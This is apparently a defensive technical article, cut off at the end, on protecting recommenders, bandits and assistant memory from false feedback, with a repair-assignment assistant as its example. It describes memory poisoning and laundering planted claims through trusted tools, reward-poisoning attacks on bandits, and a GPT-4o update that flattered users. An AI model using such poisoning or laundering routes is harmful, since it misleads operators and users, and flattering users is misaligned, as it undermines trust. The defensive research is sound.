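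The starting allowance is c/n, where c is the total damage the operator will accept and n is the number of fake identities the operator wants to withstand.

In the repair example, the assistant would predict the chance that an inspector will find a repair sound, and the inspector's result would take the place of the user's own rating. A simple rule that keeps to the limit gives each tenant a credit, which starts at c/n:

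influence = credit, but no more than 1

new prediction = old prediction + influence × (tenant's prediction − old prediction)

new credit = old credit + influence × (error of old prediction − error of tenant's prediction)

The error is the squared difference between a prediction and the result, where the result is 1 for a sound repair and 0 for a bad one.

Suppose a tenant starts at 0.01, the assistant's prediction for each repair stands at 0.5, and the tenant's "fixed" counts as a prediction of 0.9. Her first report moves the prediction only to 0.504. The inspector then finds the repair sound. The old prediction had an error of 0.25 and hers an error of 0.01, so her credit rises by 0.01 × 0.24, to 0.0124. Each further correct report multiplies it by 1.24:

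| Correct reports | Influence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 22 | 1 |

A tenant needs 22 correct reports in a row to reach full influence. If she reports "fixed" and the inspector finds the tap dripping, her prediction of 0.9 has an error of 0.81. Her credit then falls by 56 percent, and she needs four correct reports to regain it. A tenant who is right nine times in ten, which is all that a prediction of 0.9 implies, needs about 41 reports to reach full influence.

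The rule limits the damage a tenant can do. The error on one item can rise by at most 1, so she can lose all her credit but no more. Her report also never harms the actual prediction by more than the credit she loses. Over any number of reports, the harm she does minus the good she does therefore can't exceed the 0.01 credit she started with. A hundred fake tenants together can add at most 1 to the total error, less than the harm of raising the predictions for two bad repairs from 0.5 to 0.9.

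Fake tenants also gain nothing by copying earlier ratings. Once an established rater has moved a prediction to 0.9, fifty accounts that repeat "fixed" don't change it and earn no credit. Resnick and Sami compare this with a prediction market, where a trader's profit depends on the price at the time of the trade. They add that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

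### What the limit costs honest raters

The system ignores most of what an honest newcomer reports while she is building up credit. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c). To get the same protection against 10,000 fake tenants instead of 100, the company has to start everybody's credit at 0.0001, and a newcomer then needs 43 correct reports instead of 22 to reach full influence.

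Resnick and Sami also proved that no algorithm can avoid this loss, because any recommender with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of log(n/c) from every genuine rater. Their proof uses attackers who guess. Among 1,000 accounts that answer yes or no at random, about one will be right ten times in a row, and among a million, about one will be right twenty times. The more fake accounts there may be, the longer the record a system needs before it can tell knowledgeable raters from lucky ones. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough, and a robust recommender has to discard everything.

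The method suits sources that report often. A building manager who reports on five jobs a week, of which an inspector checks one in ten, earns full influence in about 44 weeks. A tenant with two repairs a year would need 11 years, even if an inspector checked every repair.

The bound has two gaps that B could exploit. It counts errors on a tap and errors on a boiler equally, so a source can earn credit on cheap repairs and use it to mislead the system about an expensive one, as in an unweighted tier system. It also covers only the immediate harm of each rating. If a false complaint about A moves the next 50 jobs to B, the system penalizes the complainer only for one wrong prediction, not for the diverted jobs. Resnick and Sami name this second gap as the main problem for further work, because an attacker can often calculate how a rating will affect later predictions.

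### Outcomes that the attacker can't write

This works only if the result used for scoring comes from someone the attacker doesn't control. Suppose the company had no inspectors and scored each tenant by how well she agreed with other tenants about the same contractor. B's friends would then confirm one another's reports. If they outnumbered the honest tenants among B's customers, the honest tenants would lose influence for telling the truth. The system would learn to give B's friends more weight, and each new fake identity would speed up the process.

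DSybil meets this condition by keeping a separate record of trust for each user, based on that user's own experience. If Alice reads a news story that several accounts recommended and likes it, DSybil may increase her trust in those accounts, regardless of what other users think of them. Once the accounts she trusts give her enough help, DSybil stops increasing her trust in any account, which leaves fake accounts fewer chances to earn trust by imitating honest ones.

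Yu and colleagues proved that the number of bad recommendations is at most on the order of D × log M. M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes together cover a large part of the good items, such as 60 percent. In a test on a year of data from the news site Digg, about 12 percent of recommendations were bad when each item had up to 10 billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. For users who had been on the system for a month before the attack, 4 percent were bad.

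The result is consistent with Resnick and Sami's because it still requires a limit on M. DSybil sets a loose limit by making every voting account solve a one-minute puzzle each week when an item gets too many votes. A million hijacked computers can then solve enough puzzles for about 10 billion accounts. D was small on Digg because a few enthusiasts voted on many stories. No tenant reports on more than a few repairs, so D would be large for the letting company and the guarantee would be weak.

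A system might also judge feedback by monitoring its own learning. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that gave its experiences less weight when its behaviour became unstable. The weight fell while the researchers corrupted the rewards and recovered once they stopped. They don't claim that such signals are enough against an attacker who adapts, and consistently false feedback might cause no instability.

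### Limiting the harm from each dishonest user

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014; published at a conference in 2016) deals with a harder case, in which users decide whether to do business with one another and nobody can check what happened. Alice may lose 1 by doing Bob a favour that gains him slightly more on average but sometimes gains him nothing. If Bob reports no benefit, Alice may have been unlucky, she may have done nothing, or Bob may be lying. A similar problem arises when a contractor and a tenant disagree about a tap.

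The protocol doesn't try to find out who lied. A central planner stores, for each pair of users, the probability that it will let them interact. All pairs start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm chooses a "cut" and a "join" value for every pair, and the planner updates

new probability = old probability − cut × old probability + join × (1 − old probability)

If the old probability is 0.8, the cut is 0.1 and the join is 0.02, the new probability is 0.8 − 0.08 + 0.004 = 0.724. Each change is small, and the proof relies partly on this, because if the best available changes are always small, the planner can't be missing a large improvement.

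Christiano compares the honest users' total benefit with what they would have got by dealing only with one another. After an average of k rounds per user, each dishonest user adds a shortfall on the order of k^(2/3) times the largest possible payoff, regardless of the community's size. Ignoring constants, that is 100 times the largest payoff after 1,000 rounds per user and 10,000 times after a million, so the shortfall per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 of that payoff. Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce the shortfall below the order of k^(1/2), or about 32 and 1,000 times the largest payoff in these two cases, because honest users have to lose that much to collect enough evidence.

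The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. But it limits only the damage per identity, so a thousand fake users may do a thousand times the damage of one. Christiano assumes that identities are verifiable. The protocol also only approves or blocks proposed deals, while the letting company's main problem is choosing the best of several contractors.

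### Trust that depends on where a report came from

A source needs a long track record to earn influence, so a system that has to judge a claim from a source it has never seen can instead use provenance, the record of where an item came from and what it was derived from. Singh (2026) tested this in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, using an assistant memory that stores a probability for each possible answer to a question. Each new report changes these probabilities according to the report's reliability, a number between 0 and 1.

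Whether the method is worth using depends on these weights. In a simulation that assigned every report the same reliability, the memory predicted the current answer correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for believing the latest report. When the assigned reliabilities matched the sources' actual trustworthiness, the memory was correct 100 percent of the time.

Singh first estimated reliability from wording, with "confirmed" raising it and "I think" lowering it. An attacker can write "confirmed" as easily as anyone else, and false claims in an authoritative style got an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh therefore set

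reliability = min(provenance, content)

where provenance is a fixed tier for the channel and content is the score for wording. Suppose B's website claims, "Confirmed: contractor A has lost its gas licence." If web pages have a tier of 0.2, the claim gets min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2, and no choice of words can raise it. An average of the two numbers would have given 0.58.

In the main test, four trusted reports established a true answer, and an attacker then sent false reports through a channel with a tier of 0.2. Over 400 trials, 50 false reports never changed the answer. A memory that took the majority view kept the true answer after three false reports but changed it in every trial with ten. The defence worked for tiers up to 0.5, however many false reports were sent, and failed above about 0.55. The tests were synthetic, and Singh assigned the tiers by hand, so the results don't show that a real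 system would classify its channels correctly.

### Why the limit is one half

With two possible answers, each report adds a fixed weight to the answer it supports:

weight = ln(reliability / (1 − reliability))

The memory adds up the weights on each side and favours the side with the larger sum. This sum is the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than the other. If each of the four trusted reports has a reliability of 0.9, their combined weight is 4 × 2.197 = 8.79.

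| Reliability of each false report | Weight | False reports needed to outweigh the four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 44 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | No number is enough |

A report with a reliability of 0.5 is as likely to be false as true, so no number of such reports provides any evidence. Above 0.5, each report adds some evidence, so the reliability an attacker needs depends on how many reports they send. Fifty reports at 0.55 are enough to outweigh the four, but a patient attacker could succeed at 0.51 by sending more.

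The formula has two further consequences that Singh doesn't discuss. First, a source with a tier below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so its report counts against the answer it supports. Second, an attacker can weaken a true belief by asserting it through a channel with a bad reputation. If web pages have a tier of 0.2, seven pages correctly stating that A has a gas licence have a combined weight of −9.7, enough to cancel the four trusted reports and make the assistant believe that A has none. The company can prevent this by setting negative weights to zero, so that reports from such sources are ignored.

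The neutral point also moves when there are more than two possible answers. Singh's rule spreads the remaining probability evenly over the alternatives, so the neutral reliability is one divided by the number of answers. If the question is which of ten contractors the landlord prefers, the neutral reliability is 0.1, and a report with reliability 0.2 counts as evidence. Under this rule, 22 such reports would outweigh four with reliability 0.9. An operator who relies on the 0.5 limit should check how many answers the memory allows and whether outsiders can add new ones.

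### When the untrusted source is right

A channel at or below the neutral point can't change a belief, whether its reports are true or false. To measure the harm of ignoring true reports, Singh sent correct information through a channel with a tier of 0.3 to contradict false reports from elsewhere. Average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. It was 88 percent when there were few conflicts and 21 percent when there was a lot of false information to correct.

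The letting company would have this problem when a tenant is the first to notice that A's gas licence has expired. One remedy is an influence cap like the one in the previous section. Each untrusted report gets a small positive weight, but their total weight is capped at, say, 2.0, which is less than the weight of one trusted report. Tenants could then settle questions on which the company has no better evidence, and if many of them disagree with a trusted source, the company can look up the licence.

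### Laundering

The min rule fails if untrusted content arrives through a trusted channel, a problem called laundering. For example, B might write its claim about A's licence into the notes field of an invoice. The company's accounting tool reads the invoice and produces a monthly summary, and the assistant gives the summary a tier of 0.9 because the tool belongs to the company.

When Singh sent false reports through a trusted tool in this way, the attack succeeded every time. It failed when the reports kept the low tier of their original source. Singh reproduced both results in a small coding assistant, where the false claim was that a project had changed its database. But Singh didn't build software that follows information through real tools, and describes that as harder than the belief update.

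Two other studies from 2026 show how much depends on knowing the real origin. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, studied assistants on small devices, where memory is scarce and every note has to earn its place. Their system, CURATOR, ranks notes by

(expected value − λ × expected harm) / size in bytes

where λ sets how much harm counts. A filter that looked only at value kept the poisoned notes, because the attacker had written them to look useful. Part of the harm term therefore depends on provenance. It rises if a note came from outside, resembles an instruction, or hasn't been reinforced in several sessions. With this score, the share of successful injections fell from 75 percent to zero, and the memory shrank from 287 to 107 kilobytes.

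Wu and colleagues fixed the provenance weights in advance, so an attacker can't retrain them. But CURATOR subtracts a penalty, which a note that looks valuable enough can in principle outweigh. Singh's rule instead sets a ceiling that a claim can't exceed, however it is worded. The reward for reinforcement could also help an attacker who can repeat a claim over several sessions.

In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) checked claims against evidence before training small language models on them. Some existing methods train on whatever surprises the model most. A lie about something the model has already learned is always surprising, and a model trained this way learned more than 99 percent of such lies. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore held back any claim that the original model confidently contradicted. This caught many lies but also honest news, since a fact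 that has changed contradicts the model just as a lie does. The check scored 0.53 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Their remedy was to accept a held-back claim if a trusted source stated the same thing. When attackers couldn't plant sources, this let the honest updates through and admitted no lies. When attackers planted matching sources for 30 percent of the lies, the system accepted those lies and performed worse than one that relied only on a language model as judge. If the assistant checks the claim "this boiler can't be repaired" by searching the internet, B can likewise publish a web page that confirms it, but B can't edit the manual that the company downloaded from the manufacturer.

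### What it takes to track derived content

To stop laundering, a system has to know what each stored item depends on, including items that its own software wrote. Singh mentions MemLineage, a memory system that records these dependencies as a graph. For the repair assistant, tracking would involve the following:

1. The software that receives an item labels it with its channel and account. The label can't come from the item's text, or B would write "from head office" on its invoices.

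2. When the assistant or a tool writes something new, it records everything it read beforehand. A summary based on an inspector's report and B's invoice gets the invoice's tier, because B may have supplied any sentence in it.

3. Outside tools pass the labels on. If a tool can't, its output gets the lowest tier of anything the tool might have read.

4. Items with the same origin count once. If one invoice leads to a summary, a note and a "job complete" entry, the assistant has one report from B and not three.

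5. Only a verified outcome raises a tier. Rewriting, translating or storing a claim doesn't make it more reliable, and neither does the assistant's agreement with it.

Yang and colleagues found that an agent's records of later tasks repeated the planted text, so the second step has to cover the assistant's own notes. If a system labels those notes "written by us", it gives the planted text the trust meant for its own writing.

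The lowest-tier rule is too strict for numbers. If an average combines 95 inspections with 5 tenants' reports, giving it the tenants' tier would treat the whole average as no more trustworthy than those 5 reports. The company can instead store the share of the average's weight that comes from untrusted sources and apply the limits from the previous section. A written summary can't be measured this way, because one sentence from an invoice may be the only one that matters.

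Low tiers also spread over time. Almost all the repair assistant's notes derive from tenants' messages or contractors' invoices, so strict tracking would eventually mark nearly all of them as untrusted. The assistant can slow this by reading each contractor's documents in a separate session and by taking only fixed fields from an invoice, such as the price and a part number from a list. Contractor B then can't insert a claim about contractor A's licence into the record, but it can still enter a false price.

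## Bandit algorithms built to tolerate corrupted feedback

Caps, anchors and weights change the reports before the bandit uses them. Some researchers have redesigned the bandit itself so that it still finds the best arm when part of its feedback is false. Their guarantees bound the loss for a given amount of false feedback. To apply such a guarantee, an operator has to know roughly how much false feedback to expect and what the attacker can see before acting.

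### The corruption budget

In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) measure the size of an attack by C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward in that round. Turning 40 "fixed" reports into "not fixed" makes C equal to 40, and lowering one reward from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.3. The corruption budget is the maximum allowed value of C.

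A guarantee stated in terms of C is an upper limit on regret that holds with high probability, whatever the adversary does within the budget. It doesn't identify the false reports or imply that C will be small. It also covers only the bandit's own choices, so the letting company would know how many jobs could go to the wrong contractor, but not whether the same reports could get B into the top tier.

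The simplest robust algorithm needs to know C in advance. It starts from the elimination rule described earlier, which drops a contractor once the plausible ranges no longer overlap. A few false reports at the start can get A dropped for good. Lykouris and colleagues prevent this by widening each range to

average ± (√(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n)

where K is the number of arms, T the number of rounds, n the number of reports on the arm and δ the accepted chance of failure. C false reports among n can't move an average by more than C/n, so the true rate stays inside the range. The same reasoning covers fabricated reports as well as altered ones.

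For two contractors with a gap of 0.10, a million jobs and δ at 1 percent, the formula gives:

| Budget C that the company assumes | Jobs B gets if nobody attacks | Most jobs B can get if the attack stays within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 7,900 | 31,700 |
| 100 | About 11,600 | 39,300 |
| 1,000 | About 37,200 | 94,800 |
| 10,000 | About 244,000 | 500,000 |

Every 100 jobs that go to B instead of A result in ten more failed repairs. Assuming a corruption budget of 1,000 therefore leads to about 2,900 extra failed repairs in a million jobs when everyone is honest. But it also prevents an attacker from getting A dropped with 300 fabricated complaints, which could keep a UCB bandit from choosing A for more than three million rounds. With a budget of 10,000, the ranges for A and B may still overlap after a million jobs, and the assistant learns too slowly to be of much use.

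### Layers that learn at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues wanted an algorithm that tolerates corruption without performing worse when there is none. When C is known, they run two copies of the elimination rule, one fast and one slow. Before each job, the algorithm picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The chosen copy picks the contractor, and only that copy learns from the report.

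If the attacker falsifies 100 reports and the slow copy handles one job in 100, about one false report reaches it on average, so it can use nearly normal ranges. Its decisions are slow but trustworthy, so when it drops a contractor, the fast copy has to drop that contractor too. Suppose early false complaints have made the fast copy drop A. When the slow copy later drops B, the fast copy has no contractors left, and the algorithm uses A, which is still active in the slow copy.

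When C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log T copies, called layers. Layer 2 handles a quarter of the jobs, layer 3 an eighth, and so on, with layer 1 handling the rest. If C is 100, layer 7 handles one job in 128 and receives less than one false report on average. Each layer can overrule the lower-numbered layers, which learn faster because they handle more jobs. The operator doesn't need to know which layer was slow enough to withstand the attack, because the fastest layer that wasn't misled will correct any faster ones that were.

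With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

Σ [(K × C × log(KT/δ) + log T) / gap] × log(KT/δ)

The sum runs over every arm except the best, and the gap is the difference between the best arm's true average and that arm's.

No algorithm can make the loss independent of C. Suppose one contractor always succeeds and the other always fails, and the adversary makes their first C reports look identical. The assistant can only guess between them, so about C/2 repairs fail. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any algorithm whose regret grows only with log T on honest feedback must lose an amount proportional to C for some budgets.

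### Giving bad arms another chance

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, got much closer to that limit by never dropping an arm. Their algorithm, BARBAR (the last letters stand for "Bad Arms get Recourse"), divides the jobs into epochs that grow roughly fourfold each time. At the end of an epoch, it estimates how far each arm lies behind the leader. In the next epoch, an arm's expected number of turns is proportional to

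1 / (estimated gap)²

The algorithm sets the leader's gap to a small positive number and halves it each epoch. If that number is 1/16 and B's estimated gap is 1/8, B gets a quarter as many jobs as A.

Each epoch's estimates use only the reports from the previous epoch. If false complaints make A look bad in one epoch, A still gets some jobs in the next, and the reports on those jobs replace the false ones. Attackers who want to keep A's estimate low must file new false complaints in every epoch, and each epoch is longer and contains more honest reports than the one before.

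The regret is at most a constant times

K × C + Σ (log T / gap) × log((K/δ) × log T)

with the same symbols as before. C now adds to the ordinary loss, whereas in the earlier bound it was multiplied by 1/gap and by two logarithms. Take a million jobs, two contractors, a gap of 0.10, δ at 1 percent and C at 100, and leave out the constants. The bound of Lykouris and colleagues comes to about 730,000 failed repairs, which is useless, because sending every job to B would cost only 100,000. The bound of Gupta and colleagues comes to about 1,300. It stays below 100,000 until C reaches nearly 50,000.

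The constants matter a great deal in practice, however. BARBAR multiplies each arm's number of turns by 1024 × ln((8K/δ) × log₂ T), which is about 10,600 in this example. Both contractors then get 10,600 jobs in the first epoch, 42,500 in the second and 170,000 in the third. The estimated gap has a minimum of a half, a quarter and an eighth at the ends of these epochs, so a true gap of 0.10 has no effect yet. BARBAR would split the entire first million jobs evenly, losing 50,000 repairs, and start to favour A only after about 1.8 million. An engineer could choose a much smaller multiplier, but the proof would no longer apply. The result is therefore more useful as support for a general design principle, which is to keep giving every arm some turns and to stop relying on old evidence, than as a source of exact settings.

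### Medians and trimmed averages

A different way to resist false reports is to replace the average with a statistic that extreme values can't move far. One is the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted. Another is the trimmed average, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose seven honest tenants rate A's work 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 out of 10, and B's friends add ratings of 0:

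| False ratings added | Ordinary average | Average without the two highest and two lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 7 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0 |

The trimmed average tolerates up to two false ratings, the number it removes from each end, meaning that they can't push it outside the range of the honest ratings. The median tolerates false ratings as long as the honest ones, six here, outnumber them. But four false ratings still lower the median to 7, which is enough to reverse the order if B's median is 7.5.

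Neither the median nor the trimmed mean helps with yes/no reports, because a false "not fixed" is not an extreme value. The median is the majority answer, so a contractor who fixes 60 percent of its jobs and one who fixes 90 percent both score 1. Trimming the same percentage from each end changes the contractors' scores but not their order, so the 41 false complaints that put A behind B under an ordinary average also do so under a trimmed one. Both statistics are useful for disputed amounts, repair times and star ratings, where one extreme value can badly distort an average.

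### Whether the attacker moves before or after the choice

The attacks described earlier beat standard bandits with a total change that grows only like log T, yet Gupta and colleagues prove that their bandit withstands a far larger total change. Both results are correct, but they assume the attacker knows different things when it acts.

In the models of Lykouris and of Gupta, the adversary knows the probability that the algorithm will choose each arm but must set the false rewards before the algorithm chooses. In Jun and colleagues' model, the adversary sees the chosen arm first. Suppose A gets a random 500 of the 10,000 jobs in an epoch, and 300 of those 500 tenants would honestly report "fixed". An adversary who can falsify 100 rounds but must act before each job is assigned will hit about five of A's jobs, lowering A's average from 0.60 to about 0.59. An adversary who first sees which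 jobs go to A can use all 100 changes on those jobs, lowering the average to 0.40.

The same difference affects how C is counted. An adversary who acts first has to prepare a false reward in almost every round to corrupt every report about an arm that the bandit rarely picks, so C comes close to T. For an adversary who acts afterwards, C counts only the few rounds when the bandit picks that arm.

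Waiting also defeats the layers, because once the fast layers have dropped A, only a slow layer can send A a job. An attacker who sees A's van then knows that a false complaint will reach a slow layer, which was supposed to receive almost no false complaints.

B's friends are in this stronger position, because a tenant knows who repaired the tap before filling in the form. In one of the motivating examples in the paper by Lykouris and colleagues, a bot can also see which advertisement has appeared before it responds. The bot triggers the advertisement by searching and then doesn't click on it, to make it look unpopular and help a competitor. An attacker who complains about every job, whoever did it, would fit the weaker model but do little for B.

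*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites an algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues that withstands an attacker who sees each choice before altering the reward, provided the total alteration has a firm limit, C. When the algorithm doesn't know C, its regret over T rounds is of the order of √T + C log T + C², so C must reach about √T for an attack to succeed, or 1,000 in a million rounds. The algorithm may lose about √T even on honest feedback. A bandit that loses only about log T plays the inferior arms so rarely that an attacker can falsify all their rewards with little total alteration.

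Other defences work against this attacker when the operator knows a limit on the corruption. The widened ranges still work because their proof doesn't depend on hiding the next choice. Liu and Lai designed a similar defence against their own arm-swapping attack. It tries every arm a set number of times, calculates how far the permitted number of swaps could have shifted each average, and enlarges the UCB bonus accordingly. Its regret is of the order of log T or the permitted number of swaps, whichever is larger. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms for both known and unknown C against an attacker who alters rewards after seeing the choice. In some of the paper's bounds C adds to the ordinary loss, and in others it multiplies it.

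### Smoothed responses

A UCB bandit is easy to steer partly because a tiny change in two estimates can switch its choice completely. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random. If the attacker can change rewards by any amount, a total change of about √(log T) over T rounds is enough to steer UCB, whereas epsilon-greedy with shrinking exploration requires about log T.

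Zuo (2024), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, offers two simple defences inspired partly by behavioural economics. The logit rule from that field shows how smoothing works:

A's share of the jobs = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (A's estimate − B's estimate)))

With k at 30 and honest estimates of 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, A gets 95 percent of the jobs. After 41 false complaints lower A's estimate to 0.498, a greedy assistant would switch entirely to B. This rule still gives A 48 percent of the jobs, so A keeps collecting honest reports. False complaints that continue for long enough still drive A's share down.

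Zuo proves that the defences achieve a competitive ratio, the reward earned divided by what the best arm would have earned, arbitrarily close to 1. A ratio of 0.99 still permits a permanent loss of 1 percent of the reward, or 6,000 repairs in a million jobs if A fixes 60 percent. The logit rule in the example sends 5 percent of the jobs to B when nobody attacks, which loses about 4,700 repairs per million jobs. A larger k reduces that loss but makes the rule more like the greedy one. With k at 100, A's share falls below 1 percent as soon as its estimate is five points behind.

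### Paying for verified rewards

If the attacker can falsify every report, any algorithm that relies on reports alone can suffer losses that grow in proportion to traffic. Rangi and colleagues therefore let the bandit pay to see some true rewards, as the letting company does when it sends an inspector. In their model, the attacker acts after the bandit chooses and can change any report within the permitted range.

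The simplest method, Secure-ETC, has two stages. The assistant first alternates between the contractors and has every repair inspected until it is almost certain which one is better. It then sends all remaining jobs to the winner and ignores the tenants' reports. False reports have no effect in either stage. The expected number of inspections is on the order of log T / gap², summed over the inferior contractors. Leaving out constants, this is about 1,400 for a gap of 0.10 and a million jobs, but only 150 for a gap of 0.30. A hundred times as many jobs would require only a third more inspections. Rangi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can restore regret of order log T if its number of inspections grows more slowly than log T.

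Secure-ETC's first stage has a small chance of never ending. A second method, Secure-UCB, avoids this by mixing inspections into ordinary operation. A worse problem for a letting company is that Secure-ETC would never detect the change if the winner's best plumber retired, so the company would have to repeat the trial from time to time.

If the company can make only V inspections and the attacker can corrupt any amount of feedback, the loss in the hardest case is at least a constant times T × √(K/V). Halving this bound takes four times as many inspections. With a million jobs (T), two contractors (K) and 10,000 inspections, T × √(K/V) is about 14,000 failed repairs, which must then be multiplied by the constant.

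Secure-BARBAR handles a limited number of inspections by combining BARBAR with an anchor. It verifies the first V/K jobs of each contractor. After that, tenants' reports may move a contractor's estimate away from the verified average by no more than

(previous estimated gap) / 16 + √(ln(2/β) / (2 × verified jobs))

where β is an accepted chance of error. At a β of 1 percent, the square root is 0.16 for 100 verified jobs and 0.05 for 1,000. For a gap of 0.10, keeping that distance below half the gap takes well over 1,000 inspections of each contractor.

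Ignoring logarithms and the number of arms, the resulting regret is of the order of C or T/√V, whichever is smaller. With a million jobs and 10,000 inspections, T/√V is 10,000, so the inspections improve the guarantee only against attackers with a budget above 10,000. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker acts before the algorithm chooses an arm. Rangi and colleagues sketch a version for an attacker who acts afterwards, but it requires a known C, and they leave the case of unknown C open.

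### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

Bose and colleagues assume a steady rate of false reports, ε, instead of a total budget. Their certificate is an upper limit on the long-run average damage. It holds for every attack strategy, including those that respond to the current estimate.

The method adds an artificial quantity, a potential, that depends only on the current estimate. If the damage now plus the expected change in the potential never exceeds some number, the average damage can't exceed that number either, because the changes in the potential cancel out over time. For contractor A, let the damage be the amount by which the estimate lies below the true 0.60, and let the potential be minus the estimate divided by the learning rate. Then

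damage + expected change in potential = 0.60 − average report ≤ 0.60 × ε

The current estimate cancels out, so the attacker gains nothing by watching it. If 5 percent of reports are false, A's estimate is at most three points too low on average.

Bose and colleagues solve harder versions of this problem by computer. They estimate the average of synthetic 20-dimensional data and train classifiers to tell two types of image apart. They choose each classifier's settings using other pairs of image types, such as 4s and 9s, then test them on a new pair, such as 1s and 7s. They also use ratings of chatbot answers to train a model that scores answers for helpfulness or correctness.

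That last test is the closest to RLHF, but the certificate covers only the linear formula that learns from the ratings. An existing language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, which the formula combines into a score. The certificate puts an upper limit on the formula's average error. It doesn't cover any single decision or a chatbot trained on the scores.

### Work from 2026

Some learning problems are hard to attack even when the algorithm has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this in systems that predict rewards with a linear formula. The test is whether an attacker could make the target behaviour look best without changing the rewards that behaviour earns. If the attacker can't, a successful attack needs a budget that grows in proportion to T.

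Suppose the assistant assumes that success changes in a straight line with price, and B is the middle-priced of three contractors. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the assistant can't rank B above both of the others. This protection depends on which contractor the attacker wants to promote, and the straight-line assumption could be wrong about honest contractors too. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that the test predicted which simulated tasks were easy to poison, but the formal result doesn't extend to tasks that the linear formula only approximates.

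Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a defence instead of designing one. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, learned to choose arms while a group of attackers learned to mislead it. Against a trained attacker, it clearly outperformed standard bandits and several built for corrupted rewards. This approach might avoid the excessive caution of algorithms designed around proofs, but it has no guarantee against an attacker unlike those in training. Training also requires simulated problems where the right choice is known.

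### Choosing a method

| What the company knows about false reports | Method to consider | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A firm limit on their number | Ranges widened by C/n | The company pays for C even if nobody attacks, and has no guarantee above it |
| No limit, but attackers must act before the choice | BARBAR, from Gupta and colleagues | The proven version learns very slowly |
| No limit, and attackers can see the choice | Inspected trials, as in Rangi and colleagues | Inspections cost money, and the trial must be repeated when contractors change |
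| A limit on their share of reports | Certificates, as in Bose and colleagues | The error never disappears, and the method covers only simple models |

The company can estimate C from the number of tenants B could recruit and the number of repairs each reports. Ten friends with two repairs a year each could file 20 false reports a year. If the company handles 2,000 jobs a year and widens its ranges for a C of 20, it needs about 850 reports on each of two contractors to drop one who is 30 points worse. A 10-point difference would take more than 6,000 reports on each, or over six years of work, and by then the friends would have filed well over 100 false reports.

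A persistent attacker therefore makes C grow in proportion to traffic, so a guarantee based on C allows a fixed loss per job. If 1 percent of reports are false, C is 10,000 after a million jobs. The K × C term in BARBAR's bound is then 20,000, or two failed repairs per 100 jobs, before applying the bound's constant factor. At 5 percent, it is ten per 100, as many as the company would lose by sending every job to B. Collecting more tenants' reports doesn't improve these figures, because the false ones keep arriving at the same rate. The company has to reduce the share of false reports or inspect more repairs.

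## Checking updates before they take effect, and testing the limits

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

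Nobody had attacked the system. The trial missed the problem partly because it judged the update by users' approval, which had helped to cause the problem. The letting company would make the same mistake if it checked a new estimate of A's work against more reports from tenants.

### From a learned change to a live one

A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Hold the change in a trial copy. The assistant keeps using last week's estimates, tiers and notes while the company applies this week's changes to a copy. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes a fault-diagnosis system that works this way. It accepts a change only if the copy does better on the cases that prompted the change and no worse on a separate set. B can influence the cases that prompt a change, so the company should rely mainly on the separate set.

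2. Freeze the copy, then pick finished jobs at random and send an inspector. The sample has to come from all jobs, because B's friends decide which jobs draw complaints. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that if the company adjusts the copy after seeing the results, it needs a new sample.

3. Release the copy for a small share of jobs, then a larger share, then all of them.

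4. Keep a snapshot of every earlier version, and a list of the reports behind each change.

5. If something goes wrong, return to the last good snapshot, then recompute the later changes without the suspect source.

A bandit that normally updates after every report would have to collect its changes and release them together, perhaps once a week.

### How many repairs to inspect

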